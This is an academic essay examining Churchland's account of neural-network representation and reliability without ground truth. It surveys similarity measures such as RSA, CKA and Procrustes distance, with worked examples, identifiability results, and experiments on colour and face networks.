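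This assessment used no labels such as "male" or "female", and the network doesn't need to contain any sentences. To that extent, Churchland has done what he promised. But the jaw measurements are ground truth. His definition replaces a list of correct answers with a table of correct distances, which may be harder to obtain. People can usually agree on who is in a photograph, but it is less clear how anyone would establish exactly how similar two faces are.

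A truth ratio can still be calculated on Churchland's account. The activation space puts A closer to B than to C, B closer to A than to C, and C closer to B than to A. As claims about the people, all three comparisons are correct for jaw width and none is correct for age. Similarly, if 92 of 100 photographs produce vectors in the region that the framework assigns to the person photographed, then the vectors are 92 percent reliable by Churchland's own conditions, and a traditional reliabilist would get the same number by counting correct identifications.

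Reliability also has to be judged for a type of process, so Conee and Feldman's generality problem comes back. The process that built the face map could be classed as gradient descent in general or as gradient descent on photographs of a few dozen people in good light, and these types may well produce accurate maps at different rates.

Churchland could easily accept all of this. He denies that truth, as logicians define it for sentences, is the main virtue of a representation, and he never suggests that accuracy is independent of the world. But this means we can't use representational success to define reliability without ground truth.

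### Comparing two maps

Churchland does give a criterion for two maps being the same that needs no ground truth. He suggests copying each map onto a transparent sheet, pinning a junction on one to a junction on the other, and rotating one sheet. If some choice of junctions and some angle makes everything coincide, the two maps portray the same thing, whatever their origin. Nobody has to read the street names or visit the city. In the same way, two networks share a conceptual framework if the distances among their prototypes are the same.

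In an earlier version, he had paired up the prototypes of two networks by the inputs that caused them, as Aarre Laakso and Cottrell did in their experiments with colour networks. The philosopher Evan Tiffany complained that this brought the outside world back in. In chapter 8 of his book, Churchland therefore pairs them by shape alone. Four prototypes form the corners of an irregular solid. One lays the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other and turns until the remaining corners meet. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so one looks for the best fit and then calculates

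similarity = 1 − average of |d − d′| / (d + d′)

where d and d′ are the lengths of corresponding edges. If three prototypes are 3, 4 and 5 units apart in one network and 3, 4 and 6 apart in the other, the only difference is 1/11 on the last edge, the average is about 0.03, and the similarity is 0.97. But if the second network has distances of 6, 8 and 10, every edge contributes 1/3 and the similarity falls to 0.67, although the second map is just an enlargement of the first. For a theory based on relative distances this is an odd result, and one would have to bring the maps to a common scale before comparing them.

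Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, Churchland's long-standing opponents, doubt that similarity can account for meaning. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), they observe that being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true of a comatose Nixon. Things are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it may look very much like the same landscape without one, even though the difference is important.

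Misplaced tigers are also a problem for Churchland's formula, because it averages over all pairs of prototypes and so treats every distance as equally important, while some distances matter far more to an animal than others. Suppose that two networks have 100 prototypes each and agree completely, except that one of them places tigers among the domestic cats. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs of prototypes involve tigers, so even if each of those 99 contributes a difference of 0.5, the similarity is still 0.99.

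According to Churchland, Fodor and Lepore mainly object that the formula compares brain states when it should compare meanings. He replies that the formula compares only the arrangement of prototypes, which two systems could share even if they differed greatly in their number of neurons and their wiring.

The underlying disagreement is about where meaning comes from. For Fodor and Lepore, a concept gets its content from a causal link to something in the world. Churchland answers that the same satellite link can drive a car's street map and a city maintenance helicopter's map of water mains and sewers, even though the two maps mean different things. This example doesn't seem to refute the causal theory, because someone had to survey the sewers to draw the second map, and a causal theorist can say the map gets its content from that survey.

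A match between two maps shows only that they have the same shape, whoever is right about meaning. Churchland himself says that a map of ancient canals on Mars could by accident match a map of the Los Angeles freeways. Two networks with identical frameworks can also share the same error, like two copies of a misprinted atlas.

### Too many matches

In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world and not its intrinsic nature. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members has any given structure, because some relation will always hold among the members in the required pattern. So if we know only that the world has a certain structure, and not which relation has it, we know hardly more than how many things there are.

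Even an untrained network perfectly maps some relation, because we can define one to fit it. For example, we can define two faces as "r-similar" to the degree that a particular network with random weights puts their points close together. That network is then a perfect map of r-similarity. If mapping any relation in the world counts as success, every network is representationally successful and the term is useless.

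Churchland makes himself more vulnerable to this than he needs to be. In chapter 8 he says the brain should be free to use any coding strategy or mapping function that helps it get around. He also holds that a map portrays its domain because of its internal structure and an abstract correspondence, and that causal connections matter only when someone uses the map.

Churchland's best reply is that r-similarity isn't a real similarity among faces. The distances between streets in Los Angeles exist whether or not anyone draws a map, whereas r-similarity is just the network's own arrangement of the faces, renamed. Matching a relation is no longer trivial once someone has specified it in advance. If three points representing faces are placed at random, the distances between them have a one in six chance of matching the order of the three differences in jaw width. Ten points have 45 distances,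 which are very unlikely to all fall in the right order by chance.

So accuracy is a substantial property relative to a chosen relation, but that choice needs a basis. Guarini and colleagues find that the choice of distance measure inside the network is similarly open, since no single measure is obviously right.

### Using the map

The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks whether a correspondence counts as representation should depend on how the system uses it. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) he discusses place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the pattern of their connections corresponds to the layout of the surroundings. Shea counts this as representation if the rat uses the pattern to plan its routes. Later processing must be sensitive to the relation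 among the internal states, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter to what the system does. R-similarity fails because it doesn't help to explain how a system does anything.

This requirement rules out many of the distances in the face network's map. Suppose again that the layer has two units, and that the output unit multiplies the first activity by 1 and the second by −1. The vectors (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1) are far apart in this space, at a distance of 0.57, but both give a weighted sum of 0.4 and therefore the same output. Even if the distance between them matches a difference in age, that match does not affect how the network sorts faces. With sixty units and one output, only differences in a single direction affect the answer. Churchland would still count distances in the other directions as part of the map.

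Churchland's treatment of mirror images shows why how a map is used matters. He counts a mirror image of a framework as the same framework because all the distances are the same. A mirror image of a street map also preserves every distance in the city, but a driver following it would turn left instead of right unless they knew it was reversed.

Churchland can reply that a map stays accurate even when nobody uses it, which seems right about accuracy. However, he rejected the pragmatist definition because he wanted representations to explain successful behaviour, and a correspondence that nothing in the system uses doesn't explain any behaviour. He therefore needs something like Shea's requirement if representations are to provide that explanation.

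Bringing success back into the definition this way need not make it circular. A system's past successes could determine which relation its map is about, while the map's current accuracy explains whether the system succeeds now. Millikan's theory has much the same form. On either account, activations alone are not enough to assess a network, because one must also know what the network was trained to do and how later layers use its activations.

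### In defence of resemblance

Churchland credits Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie with developing the same theme. They defend the old idea that representations resemble what they represent. Most philosophers had given it up because, for example, a thought about a fire engine isn't red. O'Brien and Opie answer that the resemblance is between relations. The heights of the mercury in a thermometer aren't hot or cold, but they have the same order as the temperatures. Likewise, a brain's internal states can represent faces or colours without sharing any of their properties, as long as relations among the states mirror relations among the faces or colours.

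O'Brien and Opie also require the relations on the representing side to be physical. This blocks half of Newman's objection, since a theorist can no longer choose any relation among the internal states that happens to fit, but it doesn't restrict the relations in the world. Another traditional complaint is that resemblance runs both ways. The freeways resemble the map as much as the map resembles them, yet they don't represent it. O'Brien and Opie therefore don't treat resemblance as sufficient. Something must also interpret the representation, which in an animal means roughly that the representation affects how the animal is disposed to behave toward the thing represented. In practice this brings their view fairly close to Shea's.

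Whether networks develop such resemblances is partly an empirical question. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, investigated it by training many small networks. Those that learned to categorise colours arranged them consistently, in a way that matched human judgments of which colours are alike. The networks trained on faces varied in how they arranged them, and the arrangements didn't always reflect intuitive facial similarity. The colour result supports O'Brien and Opie, but colour is a favourable case because human judgments provide an independent standard for comparison. For faces, the correct arrangement is harder to specify, so the variation could mean that some of the networks were wrong or that several maps are equally good.

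### Whether scientists can read the map

A network may use an accurate map that doesn't help the people who built the network. Philosophers of science usually ask whether a scientist can study a model and draw conclusions about the thing it models, as an engineer does with a scale model of a bridge. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that deep networks mostly don't represent their targets in this sense. On the standard accounts, someone has to interpret the parts of a model as standing for features of the target. In a simple linear model, each number has such a meaning, such as how much a crop's yield rises per millimetre of rain. The weights of a deep network have no agreed interpretation, and researchers usually just run the network and read off its prediction.

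Some philosophers think that any established practice of drawing justified conclusions from a model is enough to make it a representation. Kieval finds this more promising, but he worries that the notion becomes trivial if merely reading off a prediction counts. He isn't satisfied with probes either. They may show that a network uses information about some feature of the world, but he thinks this mainly explains the network and need not give scientists a representation they can reason with.

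Churchland and Kieval can both be right because they have different users in mind. For Churchland, the map guides the creature whose brain contains it, whether or not a neuroscientist can read it. Kieval explicitly sets aside networks that serve as models of the brain.

Kieval does allow that a deep network can represent its target if its designers build in what they already know about the subject. His example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its design reflects the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points can't be greater than the distance by way of a third. He thinks such constraints give researchers some reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that the network's internal representations track real structure, even when nobody can say exactly what those representations contain.

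This is a reason that doesn't depend on checking each output, and a defender of Churchland could use it to support the claim that a training process reliably builds accurate maps. But it comes from established knowledge of geometry and proteins, and it only narrows the possibilities. The triangle inequality excludes distances of 3, 4 and 9 among three amino acids, but it permits 3, 4 and 6 when the real distances are 3, 4 and 5. Someone has to measure the protein to discover that mistake.

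## Mathematical results: what a similarity score can and cannot establish

Churchland's formula for comparing two maps is one of many. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than thirty ways to measure how alike two sets of activations are. Nearly all of them start from the activation vectors that two networks produce for the same n inputs, x_1 to x_n from the first network and y_1 to y_n from the second. The second list can instead hold measured properties of the inputs, such as jaw widths, in which case the score compares a network with the world.

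### Four common scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Researchers compute the distance d_ij between inputs i and j in the first space and the distance e_ij between the same two inputs in the second. They then correlate the two lists of distances, where d̄ and ē are the averages:

RSA score = Σ (d_ij − d̄)(e_ij − ē) / √( Σ (d_ij − d̄)² × Σ (e_ij − ē)² )

The score runs from −1 to 1. Doubling every distance in one space does not change the score, so a copy of a map at twice the size scores 1, whereas Churchland's formula gave such a copy only 0.67.

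Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses products of vectors instead of distances. One first subtracts the average vector from every vector, so that the points are centred on the origin. For each pair of inputs, K_ij is the sum of the products of their activities, unit by unit, and L_ij is the same quantity in the second space. It is large when two points lie far out in the same direction. The standard linear version is

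CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij² )

and runs from 0 to 1.

The Procrustes distance comes from laying one set of points over the other. One rotates or reflects the first set as a whole, an operation written Q, until its points are as close as possible to their partners, and then adds up the gaps that remain:

Procrustes distance = smallest value over all Q of √( Σ |Q x_i − y_i|² )

Here 0 is a perfect match, and there is no upper limit.

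Scores based on mutual nearest neighbours ignore everything except which points are close together. If N_i is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in the first space, and M_i is the corresponding set in the second, then

neighbour score = average over i of (number of inputs in both N_i and M_i) / (number in either)

Suppose a photograph's two nearest neighbours are B and C in one network and C and D in the other. The networks share one neighbour out of three, so this photograph contributes 1/3. (Some researchers divide by k instead, which gives 1/2.)

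Each score stays the same under certain changes to a space. The table, based largely on the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, shows how changing only one of the two spaces affects each score.

| Score | Shift all points | Rotate or reflect | Enlarge evenly | Stretch one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with straight-line distances | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
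| Procrustes distance | Same if centred first | Same | Changes unless rescaled first | Can change |
| Nearest neighbours | Same with straight-line distances, can change with angles | Same | Same | Can change |

There are good reasons to ignore some changes. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, for example, and swapping two axes is one kind of reflection. Some researchers have argued that a score should also ignore stretching and shearing, as the older statistical method canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does, because the next layer could undo them. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA to this field, objected that such a score becomes useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Suppose we compare two layers of 60 units, the size of the face network, on 50 photographs. If no vector in either layer is a weighted sum of the others, some combination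 of stretching and shearing turns one arrangement exactly into the other, so the match is perfect even if one of the networks has random weights.

### Four items on a line

Suppose that the true positions of four items, A, B, C and D, on some scale are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and that a network swaps A and B, placing the items at 1, 0, 2 and 4. For the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, the true distances are 1, 2, 4, 1, 3 and 2, and the network's are 1, 1, 3, 2, 4 and 2. Both lists average 13/6. The numerator of the RSA formula is 29/6 and the denominator is 41/6, so the score is 29/41, or about 0.71.

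This is well below 1, and the network gets some comparisons wrong, such as putting C closer to A than to B. But if the task is only to separate A and B from C and D, a cut at 1.5 does so perfectly. Now suppose a second network swaps B and C instead.

| | Positions of A, B, C, D | RSA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Can one cut separate A and B from C and D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
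| First network | 1, 0, 2, 4 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.41 | Yes |
| Second network | 0, 2, 1, 4 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.41 | No |

Three scores are identical for the two networks, although the first is perfect for this task and the second gets at most three of the four items right. The scores average over all pairs, so they don't distinguish an error that crosses the boundary from one that doesn't. The neighbour score helps little here, because several distances are tied and its value depends on how one breaks the ties.

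A perfect score can be just as uninformative about a task. Suppose four items, A, B, C and D, belong at 0, 1, 2 and 3, but a network places them at 3, 2, 1 and 0. All six pairwise distances are correct and the RSA score is 1, although every item is at another's position. CKA is also 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0 after centring. A later layer that classifies items below 1.5 as A or B, and the rest as C or D, misclassifies all four.

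A later layer trained together with this network would learn the opposite rule and make no mistakes. The reversed order matters only to someone who reads the positions with a rule from elsewhere. That person would notice the reversal if they knew the real position of even one of the four items, but they could not detect it from the distances alone.

### How the choice of distance can reverse a verdict

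All of these figures used straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. A common alternative is Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference for less along directions in which the activity varies a lot anyway. If two units vary independently, with standard deviations s_1 and s_2, the distance between two points that differ by a on the first unit and b on the second is

Mahalanobis distance = √( (a/s_1)² + (b/s_2)² )

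Let three faces P, Q and R lie at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), where the two coordinates have standard deviations of 3 and 1. Suppose people judge P and Q to differ by 1, and R to differ from each of them by 2.

| Pair | Human judgment | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| P and R | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Q and R | 2 | 3.61 | 2.24 |
| Correlation with human judgment | | −0.14 | 0.98 |

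By the first measure, the network has failed to learn which faces are alike, and by the second it has learned this almost perfectly, even though its activations are the same. Shea's requirement suggests that the choice of measure depends on which differences matter to whatever uses the activations. Neuroscientists usually have a separate reason to prefer a measure like Mahalanobis distance, because their recordings are noisy and they want to give less weight to the noisiest channels. A trained network has no such noise, so we would have to calculate the standard deviations across a set of inputs, and a different set could give different distances.

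*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) cites an extensive comparison by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who found that the choice of measure also significantly affected how similar patterns of real brain activity appeared. The preferred measure differed between studies but was the same across brain regions within a study.

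### Matching structure from different features

Dujmović and colleagues show that two systems can have nearly the same similarity structure while responding to entirely different features of their inputs. This problem, which is their main concern, would remain even if everyone agreed on a distance measure.

The researchers begin with two simple mathematical systems that receive items described by two features. In one, the similarity of two items depends on the straight-line distance between them, and in the other, on the angle between them as seen from the origin. These properties can differ, since the points (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart but lie at the same angle. In an invented set of birds and bicycles, items that were close together also happened to lie at similar angles, so the two systems had highly correlated similarity structures. With dogs and airplanes from the same invented population,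 the correlation was low. The researchers call the accidental match a "mimic effect" and its dependence on the test items a "modulation effect".

They then produced both effects in real networks. They trained a standard image classifier, VGG-16, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart the categories lay in its last convolutional layer. Next they added a single coloured pixel to each image, in the same place for every image in a category, and trained new copies of the classifier on the altered images. In one condition, they chose the ten places so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the normal network. The new networks learned to use only the pixel, so they classified altered images perfectly but performed close to chance on ordinary ones.

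When the test images contained the pixels, the RSA score between such a network and the normal one was nearly as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower if the pixels' positions didn't follow the normal network's distances. On ordinary images, the score was low in every condition. The normal network classified images equally well with or without the pixel, so it wasn't using the pixel.

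The same method worked with neural recordings from a high-level visual area in macaques. The researchers placed small patches on the images so that distances between patches corresponded to distances between the monkeys' neural responses. A network that relied entirely on the patches then matched the monkeys' responses as well as one trained on ordinary photographs did.

In the earlier experiments, the researchers had positioned the patches to match the brain data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Their last experiment is more worrying. They used a well-known set of images arranged in a hierarchy, with animate things divided into humans and animals, and each of these into faces and bodies. This time they chose the pixels without using the brain data and gave related categories nearby positions. The resulting network matched human brain responses about as well as a normally trained network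 did, while a network with randomly placed pixels did significantly less well. Colour and texture probably follow such hierarchies in many collections of photographs, since two animals tend to look more alike than an animal and a ship. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that this explains any published match between networks and brains. They also think RSA is useful for testing a specific hypothesis, for example that brightness explains the differences between responses, because the researcher then builds the table of expected distances and knows what it represents.

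A follower of Churchland could reply that the relations among internal states are the representation, so the pixel network and the normal network do represent the altered images similarly. Dujmović and colleagues consider this view and answer that the match still depends on the choice of images. I would add that the pixel network is a poor classifier of ordinary photographs, so its match with a good classifier on altered images is no evidence that it is reliable on other images.

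Comparing outputs as well as activations helps to some extent. Klabunde and colleagues explain that networks with similar activations can give different outputs, and that networks with different activations can give similar ones. It is safer to infer that two networks' activations differ somewhere if their outputs are very different and their final layers alone can't account for this. Similar outputs don't support the conclusion that the activations are similar, partly because the test inputs may have been easy.

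### Recovering the truth or agreeing with another network

The pixel network would be easy to detect with ordinary photographs. Mathematicians have studied a harder case, in which even unlimited data may not determine what a network should have learned. They assume that each image is generated from a few underlying factors, such as an object's size and the brightness of the light, much as software renders a computer game. A representation is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, any network that fits the data perfectly must recover the same factors, apart from harmless differences such as their order or scale.

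Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of identifiability in *Position*, a paper on self-supervised learning (training on data without human labels). Absolute identifiability means that what the network learns is equivalent to the true factors. Relative identifiability means that what two trained networks learn is equivalent, with no claim about the true factors.

If two networks are both equivalent to the truth, and the same differences count as harmless throughout, then they must be equivalent to each other. But two networks can be equivalent to each other without being equivalent to the truth. Suppose that size and brightness vary independently, each following the same bell curve. If we plot every image as a point with these two coordinates, the points form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. If we then rotate each point around the centre by an angle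 that grows with its distance from the centre, many distances between points change, but the cloud keeps exactly the same shape and density. So the two new coordinates are also independent and follow the same bell curve.

A rendering process could start from the stirred coordinates, undo the stirring, and then draw the same collection of images. So we could not determine from any number of images which coordinates were original. If two networks both learn the stirred coordinates, their CKA with each other is 1, but their CKA with the true factors is lower.

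This is a simple case of a general result. Reizinger and colleagues explain that when the process that produces the data can be nonlinear, one cannot identify independent factors from the data without further assumptions. Mathematicians have therefore looked for sufficient assumptions, and have found some for SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph and different vectors to different photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that SimCLR recovers the true factors if these are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, if the alterations move a point equally in all directions according to a particular bell-like distribution, and if the network never gives different inputs the same vector.

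Reizinger and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. Heavy cropping, which is important for making SimCLR work, doesn't change all the factors in a photograph by a similar amount. Later work allows alterations of different strengths, but nearly all such proofs still assume unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible solution. Other results cover only some of the factors. If training randomly recolours the photographs, for instance, the proofs may cover an object's shape but not its colour, because the network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change.

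Theorems of this kind can support a claim of accuracy without anyone checking any labels. But the truth is still part of the definition, since absolute identifiability means equivalence to the true factors. The claim also depends on assumptions about how the world produces images, and someone has to find out whether those hold. Relative identifiability doesn't require true factors, and in the terms used for bathroom scales it is closer to repeatability than to accuracy. Reizinger and colleagues point out that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that different AI models are converging on one representation, concerns this relative kind of agreement.

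### Stating which changes are permitted

Whether two networks are equivalent depends on which differences count as harmless. If any rotation is allowed, a network that mixes size and brightness equally in both of its units has still recovered the two factors. If only reordering and rescaling the units is allowed, it hasn't. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about representations is incomplete until someone names the permitted changes. (The hypothesis in their title is that networks represent features as directions in activation space, and a group action is the mathematician's term for a set of permitted changes and how they move the points.)

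Under one proposal, researchers would state four things: the permitted changes to the representation, the kind of object the claim is about (such as a direction or a set of distances), the procedure that finds the object, and the property claimed for it. A claim is well formed if no permitted change can alter whether it is true. If enlarging the space uniformly is permitted, "These two faces are 1.13 apart" fails this test, but "This face is closer to that one than to the other" passes. The second claim also fails if stretching a single axis is permitted.

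Researchers aren't entirely free to choose the permitted changes, because a network's design makes some changes meaningless. Yao and colleagues give the example of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others in current language models. The model computes a vector called a query for one word and a vector called a key for another, multiplies their corresponding numbers, and adds up the products. Multiplying the first number of every key by 10 and dividing the first number of every query by 10 leaves all the products unchanged, so the model's outputs also stay the same.

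The change alters the distances among the keys. Suppose three keys are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first is 1 away from the second and 2 away from the third. After the change, the second key is (10, 0), so the first is now nearest to the third. Yao and colleagues conclude that distances and angles at this point in a model describe one way of writing down its weights and are not a property of what it computes. A widely used method of encoding word order limits such changes but does not remove the problem. Elsewhere in the same model, the change has no effect on the activations, so researchers also need to report where they measured.

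Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights and that the distances in it are real. They reply that a finding based on those distances applies only to that training run, and that anyone making a broader claim must show that it holds for other random seeds.

This seems right, though it is a rule for stating claims and doesn't settle which permitted changes suit a given purpose. That choice strongly affects whether networks count as agreeing. If every invertible stretch and shear is permitted, agreement can be trivial, as with the 50 photographs. If only shifts, rotations and reflections are permitted, models with different widths and training objectives will almost never agree, because even their absolute distances would have to match. Yao and colleagues think that most published comparisons of large models fall in between, permitting uniform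 enlargement as well, but that the researchers inherited this choice from the score they used. They add that agreement also depends on the inputs, since two networks can match on one collection and differ on another. This is the modulation effect again, and it resembles the problem of Henry's barns, where the verdict depended on which buildings one counted.

### What scores establish about accuracy

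Some conclusions about accuracy do follow from a similarity score without any labels. The Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if two networks are a distance D apart, their distances from the truth must add up to at least D:

D ≤ (first network's distance from the truth) + (second network's distance from the truth)

If two networks are a distance D apart, at least one of them must be D/2 or more from the truth. The two networks that placed the four items at 1, 0, 2, 4 and at 0, 2, 1, 4 are √6, or about 2.45, apart, so at least one of them is wrong by at least 1.22. (Both are in fact wrong by 1.41.) We can work out this bound without knowing the true positions, as long as we assume that the truth can be laid out as points on the same scale.

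The same reasoning applies to outputs. If two classifiers disagree on 60 of 1,000 images, at least one is wrong on each of those images, so one of them has made at least 30 errors. Unlike the method that estimates a network's error rate from disagreement between training runs with different seeds, this argument doesn't require the networks to be well calibrated.

Agreement between two networks doesn't guarantee that either is close to the truth. When D is 0, the inequality holds however far both networks are from the truth, as when both have learned the same stirred coordinates. Unrelated representations can also score well above zero, so a high score isn't strong evidence of agreement until chance is ruled out. Researchers correct for chance by null calibration.

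Agreement between networks is more useful once someone has checked one of them against the truth. If one network is known to be a Procrustes distance of 0.2 from the truth and a second is 0.1 from the first, the second is at most 0.3 from the truth. One set of measurements can therefore bound the error of many networks, including later ones that nobody has tested directly. But the bound covers only the inputs used in the comparison and only Procrustes distance, so a network within 0.3 of the truth may still put the one item that matters on the wrong side of a threshold.

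## Experiments on small networks: equal accuracy, different internal similarities

Churchland requires the process that built a network's map to reliably build roughly accurate maps. Nobody can judge this reliability from a single network. But if a domain has only one accurate map, a process that reliably finds it should give much the same result when restarted from different random weights. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, looked for this agreement in small networks that name colours.

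Laakso and Cottrell wanted to answer Fodor and Lepore, who had asked how anyone could tell that two networks represent their inputs in the same way if the networks have different numbers of units and each unit responds to something different. They replied that only the distances between the points representing the inputs matter, and they compared these distances as RSA does when it uses straight-line distance. With 627 colour samples, each network has 627 × 626 / 2 = 196,251 distances.

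### Colour networks with different inputs

Each sample came with readings of how much light it reflected at 61 wavelengths, and the network had to classify it as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. For their first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell kept 12 of the 61 readings and encoded them in several ways, which they compared to the senses of different "species". One encoding used 12 decimal numbers. Another represented each reading as eight binary digits, and a third spread each reading over five inputs. A further encoding used no light readings, only the sample's position in the dataset, from 001 to 627. The network could still classify samples from their position because the dataset was sorted by colour, with the first 115 samples all red.

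The researchers trained five networks with three middle units on each encoding. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 between networks with different encodings of the light. The networks that received only position numbers matched the others somewhat less well.

In a second experiment, the number of middle units varied from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation was 0.93. The arrangement in the middle layer correlated at only 0.23 with that of the light readings, so the networks hadn't simply copied their inputs. Laakso and Cottrell (2000), in *Content and cluster analysis*, later proposed the procedure to philosophers as a measure of sameness of content. Townsend repeated the experiments and got similar results.

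The high correlations look less impressive given the results for networks that received only the position numbers. Ten such networks, which differed only in their starting weights, correlated with one another at 0.94, slightly above the 0.93 among ten networks that received the light readings. Yet the correlation between the two groups was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation mostly to shorter training than in the first experiment. They may be right, but the training was long enough for networks within each group to correlate highly.

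### Face networks with equal success

Guarini and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion with the face networks described at the start. File corruption left them with 89 of their 101 photographs. They trained one network, N1, on 44 of these and tested it on the other 45, and did the reverse with N2. Both networks started from random weights, and each classified about 89 percent of the new faces correctly. They trained two more networks, N3 and N4, on all 89 photographs, and each classified all 89 correctly.

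The researchers drew a cluster plot for each network. To make one, a program joins each face to its nearest neighbour in activation space, replaces the pair with its average, joins the averages to their nearest neighbours, and continues until all the faces are in one tree. The trees for N1 and N2 overlapped in places but differed in important ways. The trees for N3 and N4 also differed from each other.

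Churchland treats a network's set of distances as its theory of its domain, so on his view these networks had different theories and were equally successful. Guarini and colleagues point out that two inconsistent theories can't both be true, but two conflicting similarity structures might both be accurate, since there may be several good ways to measure how alike two faces are. They suspect Churchland would accept this much.

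Their main objection is that we call a network reliable without knowing anything about its similarity structure. We call two trained networks reliable if they both sort faces very well and unreliable if they both do it badly, without needing to look at the middle layer first. Similarly, when we say that a two-year-old called Jasmine can tell boys from girls by their faces, we mean that we can rely on her to do it, whatever is going on in her head.

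Churchland could reply that networks that sort well must have accurate maps, even if nobody has checked. Guarini and colleagues answer that the successful sorting is the only evidence for these accurate maps. It's then unclear what the maps add, and Churchland refused to define his substitute for truth by successful behaviour. He could instead say that two perfect sorters may have maps of unequal accuracy. But then accuracy seems irrelevant to reliability, because both networks sort faces equally well.

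They conclude that Churchland has confused being reliable with what explains reliability. The difference is easy to miss with a road map, because a map is reliable only if it gets particular distances right. If it puts an exit 10 km away and the exit is really 100 metres away, the driver will probably miss it. For faces, many sets of distances may lead to equally good sorting. If so, the most we can say is that a network succeeds because it has captured one of them, which is a real explanation but a weaker one.

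### How strong the objection is

Part of this argument relies on our recognising reliability before we know whether a network has an accurate map, and that part is weak. People could identify water long before they knew its chemical composition, but water is still H2O. Similarly, we might recognise reliable networks by their behaviour even if their reliability consisted in having an accurate map. The better argument is that networks with different maps can be equally reliable, so reliability can't consist in having one particular map. This argument requires the maps to be really different, and the experiment gives only modest evidence that they are.

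One problem is that the researchers compared the trees by eye. Laakso and Cottrell had already warned that cluster diagrams are fine only for those who want to "eyeball" similarity, and said they knew of no accepted way to compare two of them rigorously. Trees can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose three faces lie on a line at 0, 1.00 and 2.01 in one network and at 0, 1.01 and 2.01 in another. The program first joins the left and middle faces in the first network, but the middle and right faces in the second. The trees look different even though the distances in the two networks have a correlation above 0.999.

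N1 and N2 had different training photographs and different starting weights, so we can't tell which made their trees differ. N3 and N4 trained on the same photographs, but their perfect score is on those photographs, not on new faces. The test sets were also small. If N1 got 40 of its 45 new faces right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to 96 percent, so we don't know that N1 and N2 were equally good.

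Churchland might also say that his condition is about whether activation vectors tend to end up in the right place, not about outputs. We need some way to describe what is wrong with the classifier that relied on snow, even when it sorts its test photographs well. I think this defence is reasonable, but it implies that a network can sort reliably without having a reliable representation.

None of this defines reliability without ground truth. Guarini and colleagues say they judge reliability by behaviour, but they count a success when the network's output matches the label, so their 89 percent is an ordinary truth ratio. They show at most that we can define a network's reliability without mentioning its internal distances.

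### Measuring the difference in face networks

Townsend replaced the comparison by eye with measurements. He used two collections of faces, CAFE (ten people with eight expressions each) and Yale (fifteen people photographed eleven times each, with changes in lighting, glasses and expression). The networks had to identify the person in each photograph. For each collection, he trained 20 networks with 80 middle units and 105 smaller ones, five of each size from 5 to 25 units.

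He then calculated three correlations for each pair of networks. The first used the distances between all the photographs, as Laakso and Cottrell had done. The second used only the distances between the average points for each person, which are Churchland's prototypes. The third used the distances between photographs of the same person.

| Distances compared | 80 units, CAFE | 80 units, Yale | 5–25 units, CAFE | 5–25 units, Yale |
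|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between all photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Between people's average points | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Between photographs of one person | 0.66 | 0.87 | below 0.1 | 0.23 |

On average, the smaller networks correctly identified the person in about 98 percent of held-out CAFE photographs and 95 percent of held-out Yale ones. But there was almost no agreement between networks on which people resemble each other. This is much better evidence than the trees provide that equally accurate classifiers can have different maps.

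It may seem odd that a correlation of 0.83 over all photographs can go with 0.07 between people. A simplified case shows how this can happen. The 80 CAFE photographs form 3,160 pairs, of which 280 show the same person. Suppose that photographs of the same person always lie 0 apart and photographs of different people lie about 1 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.13 that is unrelated from one network to the next. The contrast between "same person" and "different person" is common to both networks and contributes (280/3160) × (2880/3160) × 1², or about 0.081, to the variance of each list of distances. The unrelated part contributes (2880/3160) × 0.13², or about 0.015. The expected correlation is therefore about

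0.081 / (0.081 + 0.015) ≈ 0.84

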